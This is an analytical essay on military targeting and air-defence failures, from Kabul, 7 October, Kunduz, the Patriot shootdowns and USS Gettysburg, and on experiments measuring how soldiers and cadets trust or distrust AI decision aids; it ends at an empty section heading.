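On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike killed three men and seven children. Three days earlier, a bombing at Kabul airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people about the strike. *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (U.S. Air Force, 2021), the public summary of his investigation, attributes the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and finds no violation of law.

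The targeting team was looking for a white Toyota Corolla, the most common car model in Afghanistan. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* describes how the team came to target Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The team saw him receive a laptop bag, which fitted reports about the airport bombing. It also saw him load large containers of water for his home, which it took for explosives.

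In terms of the odds rule, the team gave ordinary events far too high a likelihood ratio. Suppose the chance that a given driver was an attacker began at one in 1,000. If each of the three clues were ten times as likely from an attacker as from anyone else, they would together raise it to about 50 per cent. If each were only twice as likely, the chance would still be below 1 per cent. (These numbers are invented, and the classified intelligence may have justified a higher starting point.)

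Lack of time is often blamed for the Vincennes disaster. The team in Kabul watched the car for eight hours, which Said still considered a compressed schedule for careful analysis. He may have been right, but the longer watch also gave the team more harmless events to misinterpret. Extra time helps only if someone uses it to look for evidence that the target is wrong. Said's recommendations included a procedure to reduce confirmation bias, and he proposed "red-teaming", or assigning people to argue against the current view.

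As on the Vincennes, the equipment displayed important information that nobody took in. Video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, and CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* quotes Said as saying the team "100% did not pick up on the child". Said thought the child was easy to miss, but Just Security argues that after two decades of strikes that killed children, someone should have been assigned to look for them.

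### The warnings before 7 October 2023

Israeli commanders missed a real threat on 7 October 2023, whereas the first two cases involved false alarms. Hamas fighters broke through the border fence around Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published the main results of its inquiries in February 2025, and a panel under retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed them that November.

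The main finding of the IDF's investigations was that the IDF had believed Hamas did not want a large war, that it could not invade in force, and that intelligence would give early warning if it tried, according to The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*. Ynetnews reports that the worst case in the IDF's plans was about 70 infiltrators at two places; about 5,000 came. Hamas had encouraged the belief with deliberate deception, according to an English summary of the findings cited in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025).

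Hamas did knock out surveillance cameras along the border, DW reports, but only during the assault, too late to affect the decisions of the night before. A more serious gap in electronic surveillance came from a choice about whom to track. Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had a policy of tracking senior Hamas leaders and not lower-ranking fighters, so it had no location data from the thousands of phones and radios in use that day.

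Even so, there were warnings from junior analysts and from the border sentries, many of them women. Hanauer and Connell (2024) list several in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for an American defence research institute. Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in Unit 8200 wrote to senior officers that Hamas had practised an invasion plan, which the Israelis called "Jericho Wall". Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes how officers explained each sign away.

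| What arrived | How officers interpreted it |
|---|---|
| Hamas fighters training for an invasion | Aspiration, or a show |
| The sergeant's warning about the plan | "It sounds imaginary to me", according to a lieutenant colonel |
| Dozens of Israeli SIM cards coming into use in Gaza | The same thing had happened before |
| Suspicious movements of rockets | Hamas feared assassinations, after a leak from an Israeli cabinet meeting |
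| An unusually quiet border on Friday 6 October | A welcome calm after a summer of riots |

The last row is a good test for confirmation bias. Quiet on the border is reassuring evidence only if riots there would have been worrying. If someone takes riots as a sign that Hamas wants better terms and quiet as a sign that it has them, neither observation can weaken their belief.

According to an inquiry by Israel's domestic security agency, Shin Bet, reported by Michigan Public (2025), 45 SIM cards came into use from the evening of 5 October. Agents dismissed them because a similar number had come into use at the same time a year earlier and nothing had followed. But The Jerusalem Post reports that Hamas had nearly launched mass invasions in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023, which Israel learned only during the war, from prisoners and captured documents. The earlier SIM cards may therefore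 have been preparation for an attack that Hamas called off. If so, agents mistook a correct warning for a false alarm, then used it as a reason to dismiss the next one.

Judging signs one at a time also made them easier to dismiss. Suppose the chance of a mass attack on any given night was one in 10,000, and each of five signs was five times as likely before an attack as on a normal night. One sign alone raises the chance to about one in 2,000, which is too low to act on. All five together raise it to 24 per cent if they are independent. They probably were not, because a single cause, such as fear of assassination, could have produced several of them. In that case the combined chance would be lower.

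But a chance of attack far below 24 per cent would have justified raising the alert. If being caught unprepared would be 1,000 times as bad as a disrupted holiday weekend, an alert is worthwhile once the chance of an attack exceeds one in 1,000. The IDF did not raise readiness for the 671 soldiers then with the Gaza division, 157 of whom died in the fighting.

Probably no one officer could have done this calculation that night. Ynetnews reports that the signs circulated in fragments, partly because intelligence officers wanted to protect their sources. The head of the air force was not briefed, and the head of military intelligence knew of the signs but did not join the night's discussion. The IDF's investigators thought an alert would probably have followed if one authority had seen everything.

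### How far over-reliance on technology explains the failure

A common explanation is that Israel trusted its technology too much. A military correspondent quoted by DW wrote that the whole leadership "became addicted" to intelligence from sophisticated systems. Some evidence supports this explanation. The Times of Israel reports that the IDF had designed the fence for riots and small raids, and that commanders stationed fewer troops on the border because they were overconfident in it. Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) describes flawed assumptions about Hamas that went back years.

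Excessive trust in technology is a poor explanation for why the warnings failed. The SIM cards were a technical signal, so officers who trusted technology too much would have taken them more seriously. Instead, officers discounted them much as they discounted the sergeant and the sentries. According to Israel National News, the Turgeman panel concluded that the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence, and that professional analysis of the information already collected could have prompted an alert.

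Commanders did not comply with the alerts they received, but they relied heavily on the absence of an unmistakable warning, which they assumed a real invasion would produce. That assumption probably came partly from pride in Israeli surveillance. Over-reliance on technology can explain fairly well why so few soldiers were at the border, but the belief that Hamas would not invade better explains why nobody sent more.

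One objection is that the signals look clear only in hindsight. Investigators who know about the invasion can pick out five signs of it from that night, but by the IDF's own account there were also numerous "reassuring" ones. Similar signs had come and gone for years. The Air Force likewise says of Kabul that what is clear now was less clear at the time.

The reply about hindsight is partly right, but it is a better defense of the failure to predict the attack than of the failure to prepare for one. Judging how well the signs predicted an attack requires comparing the number of nights when similar signs appeared and nothing happened with the number when Hamas attacked or nearly did. Suppose similar signs had appeared on 20 nights and Hamas had attacked on one of them. An officer who predicted an invasion each time would have been wrong 19 times, and soldiers would have learned to ignore the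 alerts. But a one-in-20 chance of attack would still have been enough to justify calling some battalion commanders back from leave.

It also can't account for what people wrote beforehand. The sergeant's warning came before the attack. At 3:03 that morning, also before the attack, Shin Bet told other security agencies that the phones, with additional signs, "could point to Hamas offensive activity". At 4:30 the head of Shin Bet briefed his deputies, and a team went south. Its orders were to prepare for a possible infiltration, the kind of attack they already believed Hamas could make.

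## Accurate output ignored after an earlier failure

Israeli agents dismissed the SIM card activations of October 2023 partly because similar activations a year earlier had seemed to mean nothing. Many people worry that users will likewise stop believing a decision aid after it errs, and then ignore it when it is right. Laboratory findings on lost trust make this plausible, but a clear case in the field is surprisingly hard to find. It would require evidence that people rejected accurate output because of the earlier failure, and operators seldom explain why they stopped checking a system's output.

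The American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 comes closest to a case of people ignoring accurate output after an earlier failure. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and a shootdown by the cruiser USS Gettysburg in 2024, people mostly trusted equipment they should not have trusted.

### The attack on the hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship, a large aircraft that circles a target while firing at it, attacked a trauma centre run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). Major General William Hickman led the inquiry. Censors removed most names and times from the published report, U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), but left long passages of the crew's recorded conversation, which are unusually good evidence of what people thought at the time.

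The Taliban had taken the city five days earlier, and American special forces had been fighting for almost four days with little rest. An Afghan unit planned to raid a compound of the National Directorate of Security (NDS), Afghanistan's intelligence service, which the Americans believed the Taliban now held. The Afghans gave the compound's coordinates to the American ground commander, who passed them to the gunship through a controller, a soldier who directs air attacks by radio. The commander and the controller could not see the compound and did not tell the crew this.

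The crew took off 69 minutes early, without the usual briefing or any chart of protected sites. A communications system then failed on the way, so an email showing the hospital's location never reached the aircraft. Over Kunduz, the crew moved to a more distant orbit to avoid a threat from the ground, and the sensors were less accurate from there.

| Moment | Where the coordinates led | What the crew did |
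|---|---|---|
| First search, from the distant orbit | An open field 329 metres west of the NDS compound | Looked for a building nearby and found a large complex about 300 metres away, which was the hospital |
| Second search, from directly over the city | The NDS compound | Asked the controller for a better description of the target |
| After the description | Still the NDS compound | Decided that the hospital fitted better |

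Soon after the first search, the navigator asked the controller whether the large complex was the target. The ground commander checked with the Afghans, and the controller said yes about 15 seconds later. This was weak confirmation, because nobody on the ground could see the complex and the crew had not passed on its coordinates. The coordinates might have exposed the mistake, since a headquarters had already given the ground commander's force the hospital's location. Meanwhile, the crew had replaced the target location in the aircraft's fire-control system with the hospital's.

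For the second search, the operator of the television sensor pointed it at the original coordinates again. The coordinates had been right all along, and only the aircraft's position had changed. Some accounts make this search sound automatic. KIOS (2015), reporting a briefing by General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, says the computer system began showing the correct target once the aircraft came closer.

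The operator now saw a large, hardened building that he thought could be "more like a county prison with cells". This was a good clue because the controller had also called the target a prison, according to an official account quoted in the Daily Herald's *Afghan hospital said to be misidentified before being bombed* (2015). The operator wanted to be "100% sure that this is the correct compound" before anyone declared people there hostile. The navigator answered "Copy", and the pilot said nothing.

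A speaker, apparently the controller, expressed "great confidence in the grids passed". The navigator then told the controller that the coordinates had led to an open field. By then the same coordinates led to a different compound, but nobody told the ground force.

The controller now described a compound with an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. Hickman's team noted that the wall and buildings matched a typical Afghan urban area. The gate was more distinctive. The hospital had a vehicle gate with a covered overhang on its north side, while the only vehicle gate the crew could see at the NDS compound was on the south. After discussing whether the overhang counted as an arch, the crew settled on the hospital.

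After watching for 68 minutes, they opened fire at 2:08 a.m. and fired 211 rounds in half an hour. Hickman counted at least 30 dead and about 37 wounded. MSF later raised the death toll to 42, according to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*.

### Did the open field make the crew distrust the coordinates?

Hickman found that the navigator "ignored an accurate target grid location in favor of a vaguely described compound". That finding does not explain why the navigator did so. According to the official account in the Daily Herald, failing to find the target from the coordinates "led the aircrew to rely heavily on the physical description". A later official summary quoted by KPBS (2016) gives the same order of events and attributes the first failure to the aircraft's distance. It is therefore fairly well established that the failure led the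 crew to use another source of information, but it is an inference that they also stopped believing the coordinates.

Some of the recording supports this explanation. During the first search, the sensor operator said that the hospital was the only large complex in the area "unless the grids are off", so at least one person had considered that the coordinates might be wrong. The navigator was still talking about the open field after the second search had led somewhere else. The laboratory findings would predict that an early failure continues to influence users after the system has recovered.

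The sensor operator's calibrated trust is evidence against it. He had watched the first reading fail, but he understood that the distant orbit had made it inaccurate, and he gave more weight to the second because the aircraft was closer. The navigator may have disbelieved him or not taken in what he said, and the reply "Copy" is consistent with either.

Some invented numbers show how a moderate loss of trust could have changed the decision. Suppose the target is equally likely to be either of two compounds, and that coordinates used from directly overhead lead to the right one 95 per cent of the time. The second search then favours the NDS compound by 19 to 1. If the description of the gate favours the hospital by 5 to 1, the combined evidence favours the NDS compound by 3.8 to 1, making it 79 per cent likely. But if the crew remembers the open field and treats the coordinates as right only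 two times in three, the second search favours the NDS compound by only 2 to 1. The description of the gate is then the stronger evidence, and the crew is 71 per cent sure that the target is the hospital.

The crew could have reached the same answer while fully trusting the coordinates, if it overrated the description. If it weighted the gate at 50 to 1 instead of 5 to 1, the gate would outweigh even a search that is right 95 per cent of the time. One crew member later wrote that, from the controller's information, "we knew with 100% certainty" which compound was the target. Campbell described the crew as "fixated on the physical description", according to KIOS. Both remarks suggest overconfidence in the description more than distrust of the coordinates. By then, the crew had watched the hospital for some time and the controller had said the people there were hostile, so ordinary confirmation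 bias would have pushed the crew toward the same answer.

The first failure still mattered, because the crew would probably never have looked at the hospital if the coordinates had led them to the NDS compound from the start. Kunduz therefore supports a link from failure to harm, with distrust as one plausible step between them.

The crew could also have caught the mistake without trusting the sensor. The NDS compound was 506 metres from the ground force and the hospital was 928 metres away, so asking about the distance might have been enough. Reading the hospital's coordinates back to the controller would have been better. The crew sent them to a headquarters one minute before firing, and nobody acknowledged the message.

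Blame fell mainly on people. CENTCOM attributes the attack to human errors "compounded by process and equipment failures", and the investigation identified 16 service members for possible discipline. Senior commanders treated the equipment failures as a mitigating factor when they chose administrative measures such as reprimands and retraining. They were presumably referring mainly to the failed communications, since the coordinates were correct.

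### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the Patriot cases, the system's output was wrong, so nobody could have been at fault for rejecting it. The cases can show how an armed force responds to a well-known failure and whether its correction helps.

On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew members. The battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as Patriot's own. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes two safeguards that failed. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had limited information about the aircraft around them. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system, in which a friendly aircraft answers a coded radio query, also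 failed, either on the Tornado or at the battery.

According to Breaking Defense, much of Patriot's software came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles high in the atmosphere. Almost everything a radar detected there would have been hostile, and missing one missile could have killed millions of people, so a bias towards firing made sense. That bias was less suited to Iraq, where, in the first 30 days, aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and Patriot batteries faced only nine ballistic missile attacks that they might have had to counter.

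Even a very small error rate is dangerous under those conditions. Suppose Patriot mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile and recognised every real missile. It would have produced about four false missile tracks alongside the nine real ones, so about 30 per cent of its missile labels would have been wrong. This is only an illustration, because many sorties never came near a battery. Two of Patriot's 11 actual launches brought down allied aircraft.

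The soldiers had little reason to expect this. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, observed in 2005 that operating Patriot autonomously had required them to trust its automated functions. The Army had sent the batteries to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks, which leave little time for checking. Patriot also had a strong reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. When there turned out to be few attacks and many friendly aircraft, the crews were unable to question what the system displayed.

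After the Tornado shootdown, the Army stopped Patriot from firing automatically by putting the launchers on standby. Batteries left the software in automatic mode so that it could keep tracking threats. On 2 April, a sensor error produced a report of an incoming Scud missile. An officer ordered crews to "bring your launchers to ready", meaning that they should prepare to fire. But this reconnected the launchers to the software, which was still in automatic mode and fired. The missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

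That is Breaking Defense's account, but Brookings cites a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses in which Patriot recommended firing and an operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". The two accounts also differ on whether an automatic system shot down the Tornado or soldiers did so on its recommendation. If an operator approved the launch against the F/A-18, it was a clear case of automation bias. If the launchers fired once they reconnected, the main mistake was misunderstanding the system's mode, and Patriot was not working as a decision aid at that moment.

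Neither account describes soldiers who had become suspicious of Patriot's tracks. The Army had become more cautious about letting the system fire, but the soldiers were no better at telling a false missile from a real one. According to Breaking Defense's account, this caution contributed to White's death, because the standby arrangement made an ordinary order mean something the officer did not intend. Distrust of a system can therefore cause harm by leading to a hasty workaround, even when no one ignores accurate output.

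Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft. This is weak evidence that pilots had lost confidence in Patriot after the Tornado was shot down, because a pilot warned of a radar lock over enemy territory has seconds to react and may not know whose radar it is. Reluctance to fly near friendly batteries would be better evidence of lost trust, and it would have been a sensible response to the risk.

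### John Hawley's findings and the Army's correction

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who took part in the Army's study of the 2003 incidents, had worked on Patriot for 35 years by the time he published his conclusions in 2017. His main point was that a person who only watches an automated system provides little protection. In a passage quoted by Brookings, he wrote that "humans are very poor at meeting the monitoring and intervention demands" of such work. After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic".

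Hawley also argued that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules require. An operator's authority to stop a launch does little good if they cannot tell when the machine is wrong. He called it a myth that more automation requires less human expertise. To intervene at the right moment, operators need to know a complex system deeply, including the conditions in which it tends to mistake aircraft for missiles.

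This suggests that over-trust is more a lack of knowledge than an attitude. Telling soldiers to be more sceptical would not have helped much, because without a way to check individual tracks they could only accept them all or doubt them all. The Army reformed and expanded Patriot training after 2003, but not enough to satisfy Hawley, who complained that crews still understood too little. He did not complain that they had started rejecting good output.

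The Army also changed its rules about who fires. By about 2020, crews could engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which the system tracks a target and a person decides whether to shoot. Crews could still choose automatic mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and usually did. It is sensible to vary trust by task, since ballistic missiles leave very little time to decide.

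However, the rule protects an aircraft only if the system classifies it as an aircraft. Patriot labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 a ballistic missile, so both would have fallen into the group for which automatic firing is normal. Protecting a misclassified aircraft requires better classification, a working IFF system or a crew that knows what else to check.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

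*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the Army's management of Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's management of Aegis as biased towards the human. If so, a Navy crew should be more likely to err by overriding the machine. The Gettysburg is an Aegis cruiser that had already had weeks of equipment trouble, so it should be a good place to look for distrust.

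Shortly before midnight Greenwich time on 21 December 2024, the ship fired two missiles at F/A-18s from its own carrier, the Harry S. Truman, in the Red Sea. The first hit its target after the two crew members had ejected, and the second missed by one or two aircraft lengths. The Navy's investigation found that the incident was entirely avoidable, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

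Two systems that should have identified the jets had been unreliable. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share tracks, had "noticeably degraded" and had regular outages. That night it was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., and the launches came more than two hours after it was restored. The IFF system had also broken down several times, and the strike group had done little about it.

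Investigators blamed, among other things, an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. Distrust of both systems after these faults might instead have led the crew to dismiss correct signs that the jets were friendly. The Washington Times (2025) explains how the crew could hold this false belief after weeks of trouble. The shift had just changed in the ship's combat information centre, and the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction and saw the returning jets as unknown contacts.

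The operators relied on silence, in the sense that term has for alarms: they took the lack of a friendly reply as a sign that a contact was not friendly. This is reasonable only if the equipment would have picked up a reply. Suppose a missile never replies, and a friendly jet fails to reply once in 100 times when IFF works but half the time when it is faulty. If a contact is ten times as likely to be a jet as a missile before the IFF check, one that doesn't reply is 91 per cent likely to be a missile when the equipment works, but only 17 per cent likely when it is faulty. More distrust of the IFF system would have helped the operators.

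Knowing that the IFF equipment was faulty might not have been enough to prevent the misidentification. Observers on the Gettysburg also believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. Suppose that belief made a missile ten times as likely as a jet before anyone considered the IFF. Even an operator who knew about the fault would then have been about 95 per cent sure of a missile. The belief came from poor communication between people, since some messages went unacknowledged as the jets returned and not every unit had received the night's air defence plan.

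The crew overlooked correct information. According to The Washington Times, "multiple data points" should have indicated friendly aircraft. At about the time of the launches, the strike group's legal adviser noticed "blue tracks", the usual colour for friendly forces, on what others had identified as an anti-ship missile. At least one display in the group was therefore correct. No published finding shows that some operators on the Gettysburg discounted similar tracks because Link 16 had failed earlier that evening. That explanation is possible, but it fits poorly with the finding that people believed the network was working.

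Other pressures explain the mistake at least as well. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the attack came seven days after the strike group entered the Red Sea and hours after its first strikes in Yemen. Houthi forces responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected. The Gettysburg and the Truman had also been apart for nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea during the deployment, and a strike group official complained that their joint training had lasted only two days and left no time to fix what went wrong.

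The investigators held the captain responsible for the decision, which they found neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information available to him, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). But they also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, took part of the blame for failing to assess the combined risk of poor equipment and limited practice. He had seen the whole record of faults and called for more doubt, writing that a proper assessment would have inspired "a questioning attitude".

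The Gettysburg case suggests that operators' distrust is a weak safeguard because it can be lost when the shift changes. The people who had worked with the faulty equipment had good reason to doubt it, but the people on watch did not share that doubt. An on-screen warning that IFF was unreliable would have remained after the shift changed.

### Friendly fire over Kuwait in 2026

Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), issued the same day, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

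A fighter may have shot down the F-15s, although the term "air defences" suggests a ground-based system such as Patriot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who said at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* notes that visible damage to one aircraft was consistent with a missile from behind. Neither government had confirmed the weapon when that article appeared, and no official findings seem to have been published since.

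Commentators wrote about the incident before any findings were available. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* compares it with the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 but acknowledges that the cause might not be known soon. The comparison would be weak if a fighter pilot fired, because a pilot can have ways to identify an aircraft that a ground crew looking at a radar track does not.

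*Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports an interview on Iranian state television on 17 June in which three men who said they were pilots claimed to have attacked an American base in Kuwait with two F-5 fighters and caused the confusion. This explanation suits Iran, but it is plausible that real enemy jets nearby made friendly ones look more suspicious, and Centcom did mention attacks by Iranian aircraft. To connect the shootdowns with distrust, investigators would have to establish what the Kuwaiti pilot's radar, IFF and ground controllers indicated, and whether an earlier fault had given the pilot a reason to doubt them.

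## Whether military personnel trust AI advice too much or too little

Accident investigations seldom establish how much people trusted their equipment, so some researchers have observed how soldiers and trainee officers use a decision aid in experiments. The participants mostly did not accept AI advice blindly. Yet reports from the war in Gaza describe officers approving AI-generated targets in seconds. Both could be true, because people may follow a machine they don't trust if they have orders to use it or no time to check it.

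### The case for each fear

Most official concern is about too much trust. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* notes that both an international declaration on military AI and the draft text of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons mention automation bias. Kahn and colleagues argue that officers might be especially prone to it because fast battles reward handing decisions to a machine, officers who know their own limits may overrate a system that promises accuracy, and many lack the training to recognise where AI fails. A good aid can make the bias worse. In a review they cite, people followed more bad advice from aids that were always highly accurate than from aids whose accuracy varied.

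The opposite fear is that people avoid machines when lives are at stake. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, complains that lawyers and ethicists often assume officers will rubber-stamp an AI's targets, although research in other high-risk settings has found reluctance to rely on machines. Some military evidence also suggests reluctance. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, describes a 2017 study in which Schneider and Macdonald found that soldiers who direct air strikes trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings.

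### West Point cadets identifying aircraft

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues recruited 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. The members of the public came from nine countries, were all aged 25 or under and had some university education. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures and learned the right answers. Then they had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten more pictures, in which parts of the aircraft were obscured.

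After most of their first answers, participants received advice and could then change their minds. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and said it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time however they described the adviser.

The main results cover only the easier pictures with AI advice, because participants could check those against a guide.

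| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9 per cent) | 143 (9.0 per cent) |
| Coded as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4 per cent) | 718 (45.1 per cent) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3 per cent | 18.2 per cent |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because they include trials in which the advice was right. The last row excludes those trials and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. By both measures, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

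Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent right in practice, while the public got 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. But adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference.

The three-year gap between the surveys is harder to dismiss. Chatbots became widely used in that time, and many people learned that AI can sound confident when it is wrong. The researchers reply that the task does not depend on knowing about technology and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. Even if so, people could still have become more wary of AI. A comparison with civilians tested in 2025 would settle the question.

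Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the public. Paying attention to testing is a good habit for an officer, although in this experiment the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy.

### What the 45 per cent figure measures

The similar rates of rejecting correct advice may not mean that cadets and civilians distrust AI about equally, because some of the recorded rejections may have been agreement. The researchers define following advice as changing one's answer to match it, and the published counts suggest that they coded participants whose first answer already matched the advice as rejecting it.

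The 236 cadets each saw five easier pictures, or 1,180 in total, and received AI advice on about 44 per cent of them. That is about 520 trials, so the 516 analysed must include nearly all of them, even those in which the cadet and the AI agreed. The advice would have been correct in about 258. If 229 of those were real rejections, cadets answered wrongly 89 per cent of the time when the AI was right, which is very unlikely given that they scored 77 per cent in practice.

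If the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in practice, then in about 199 of the 229 "rejections" the cadet had agreed with the AI from the start. Correct advice would have contradicted a wrong first answer about 59 times, and cadets would have rejected it in 30 of those cases, or about half. If time pressure had cut their accuracy to 60 per cent, they would have rejected it in 74 of 103 cases, or 72 per cent. The true rejection rate is therefore very uncertain, and the 45 per cent figure is poor evidence that cadets are as averse to AI as the public.

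Even someone who knowingly keeps an answer that differs from the aid's may not distrust the aid. Under the odds rule, a cadet who is sure enough of an answer should keep it when a fairly accurate aid disagrees. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The advice was also no better than a coin toss, so ignoring it was a good policy, although participants had no way of knowing that.

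### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from a larger survey by Horowitz and Kahn of 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people who know nothing about AI would avoid it, those who know a little would rely on it too much, and those who know a lot would fall in between. The results broadly matched this prediction. Those with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it, while over-reliance appeared at fairly low levels of knowledge and levelled off at the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence.

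If the same pattern holds in armed forces, a short introductory course on AI could increase over-reliance before further training reduces it. This is only a possibility, because the survey compared different people and did not train anyone. The evidence about real experts is also limited, since only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly, although knowledge was just one part of the measure. Among the West Point cadets, 33 of 236 answered both correctly.

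### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting aid

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, is the largest experimental study with military personnel. In two experiments using a replica of a real targeting aid, 2,015 Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve strikes. Shereshevsky reports that they were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the aid. The difference was greatest when the strike was likely to cause a lot of civilian harm. Neither his summary nor the paper's abstract gives the size of this difference, so it is hard to tell how much it would matter in practice.

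It is reasonable to want stronger evidence before approving a strike that could kill many civilians, whether the advice comes from an officer or the aid. That does not explain why participants were more cautious about the aid. Perhaps they felt that they could question an officer, or that an officer would share the blame if the strike went wrong.

The reported results also don't show whether people were right to reject a strike, because they measure how often people approved strikes, not how often they should have. Suppose 50 of 100 proposed strikes are sound, and personnel approve 80 when officers propose them and 70 when the aid does. They trust the aid less than the officers but still approve at least 20 unsound strikes on its recommendation. Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias. That seems to mean that participants did not favour the machine over people,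 but they could still have relied on it more than they should.

More detailed information eliminated the difference between the aid and the officers. A reader's comment on Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, describes the added information as three points of source data for each scenario. The paper's abstract, which Schneier reproduces, concludes that such features reduce aversion and promote "more thoughtful evaluations". They may, but an explanation could also increase approvals simply by making a recommendation more persuasive, as agreement between the two assessments did in the used-car experiment. A good test would include strikes where the source data undermines the recommendation and check whether approvals fall.

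According to the same reader, participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives. If so, approvals partly reflect how people feel about the enemy, and a high approval rate in wartime would be a poor measure of trust in the aid.

### Australian trainees who ignored the labels

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues question whether people will pay attention to military AI, as both optimists and pessimists about it tend to assume. They showed 81 Australian trainee officers 12 short video clips each and asked them to act as gunners protecting a reconnaissance team. In each clip, a stranger appeared with either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera. The trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders required them to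 identify hostile intent first.

Some clips had labels that imitated the output of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels detectably changed how often the trainees decided correctly. The object the stranger was carrying mattered much more. In one set of clips, the published coefficients, read as an ordinary logit model, imply that trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29 per cent when the stranger had a camera. The trainees apparently shot at most of the people with cameras, so a reliable label could have helped them a great deal.

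The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues suggest this may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. They also suggest that people prefer what they see for themselves to second-hand information. If so, the result is less applicable to targeting aids, because an officer reading a list of names usually has no picture to check. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

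### American officers and systems they do not trust

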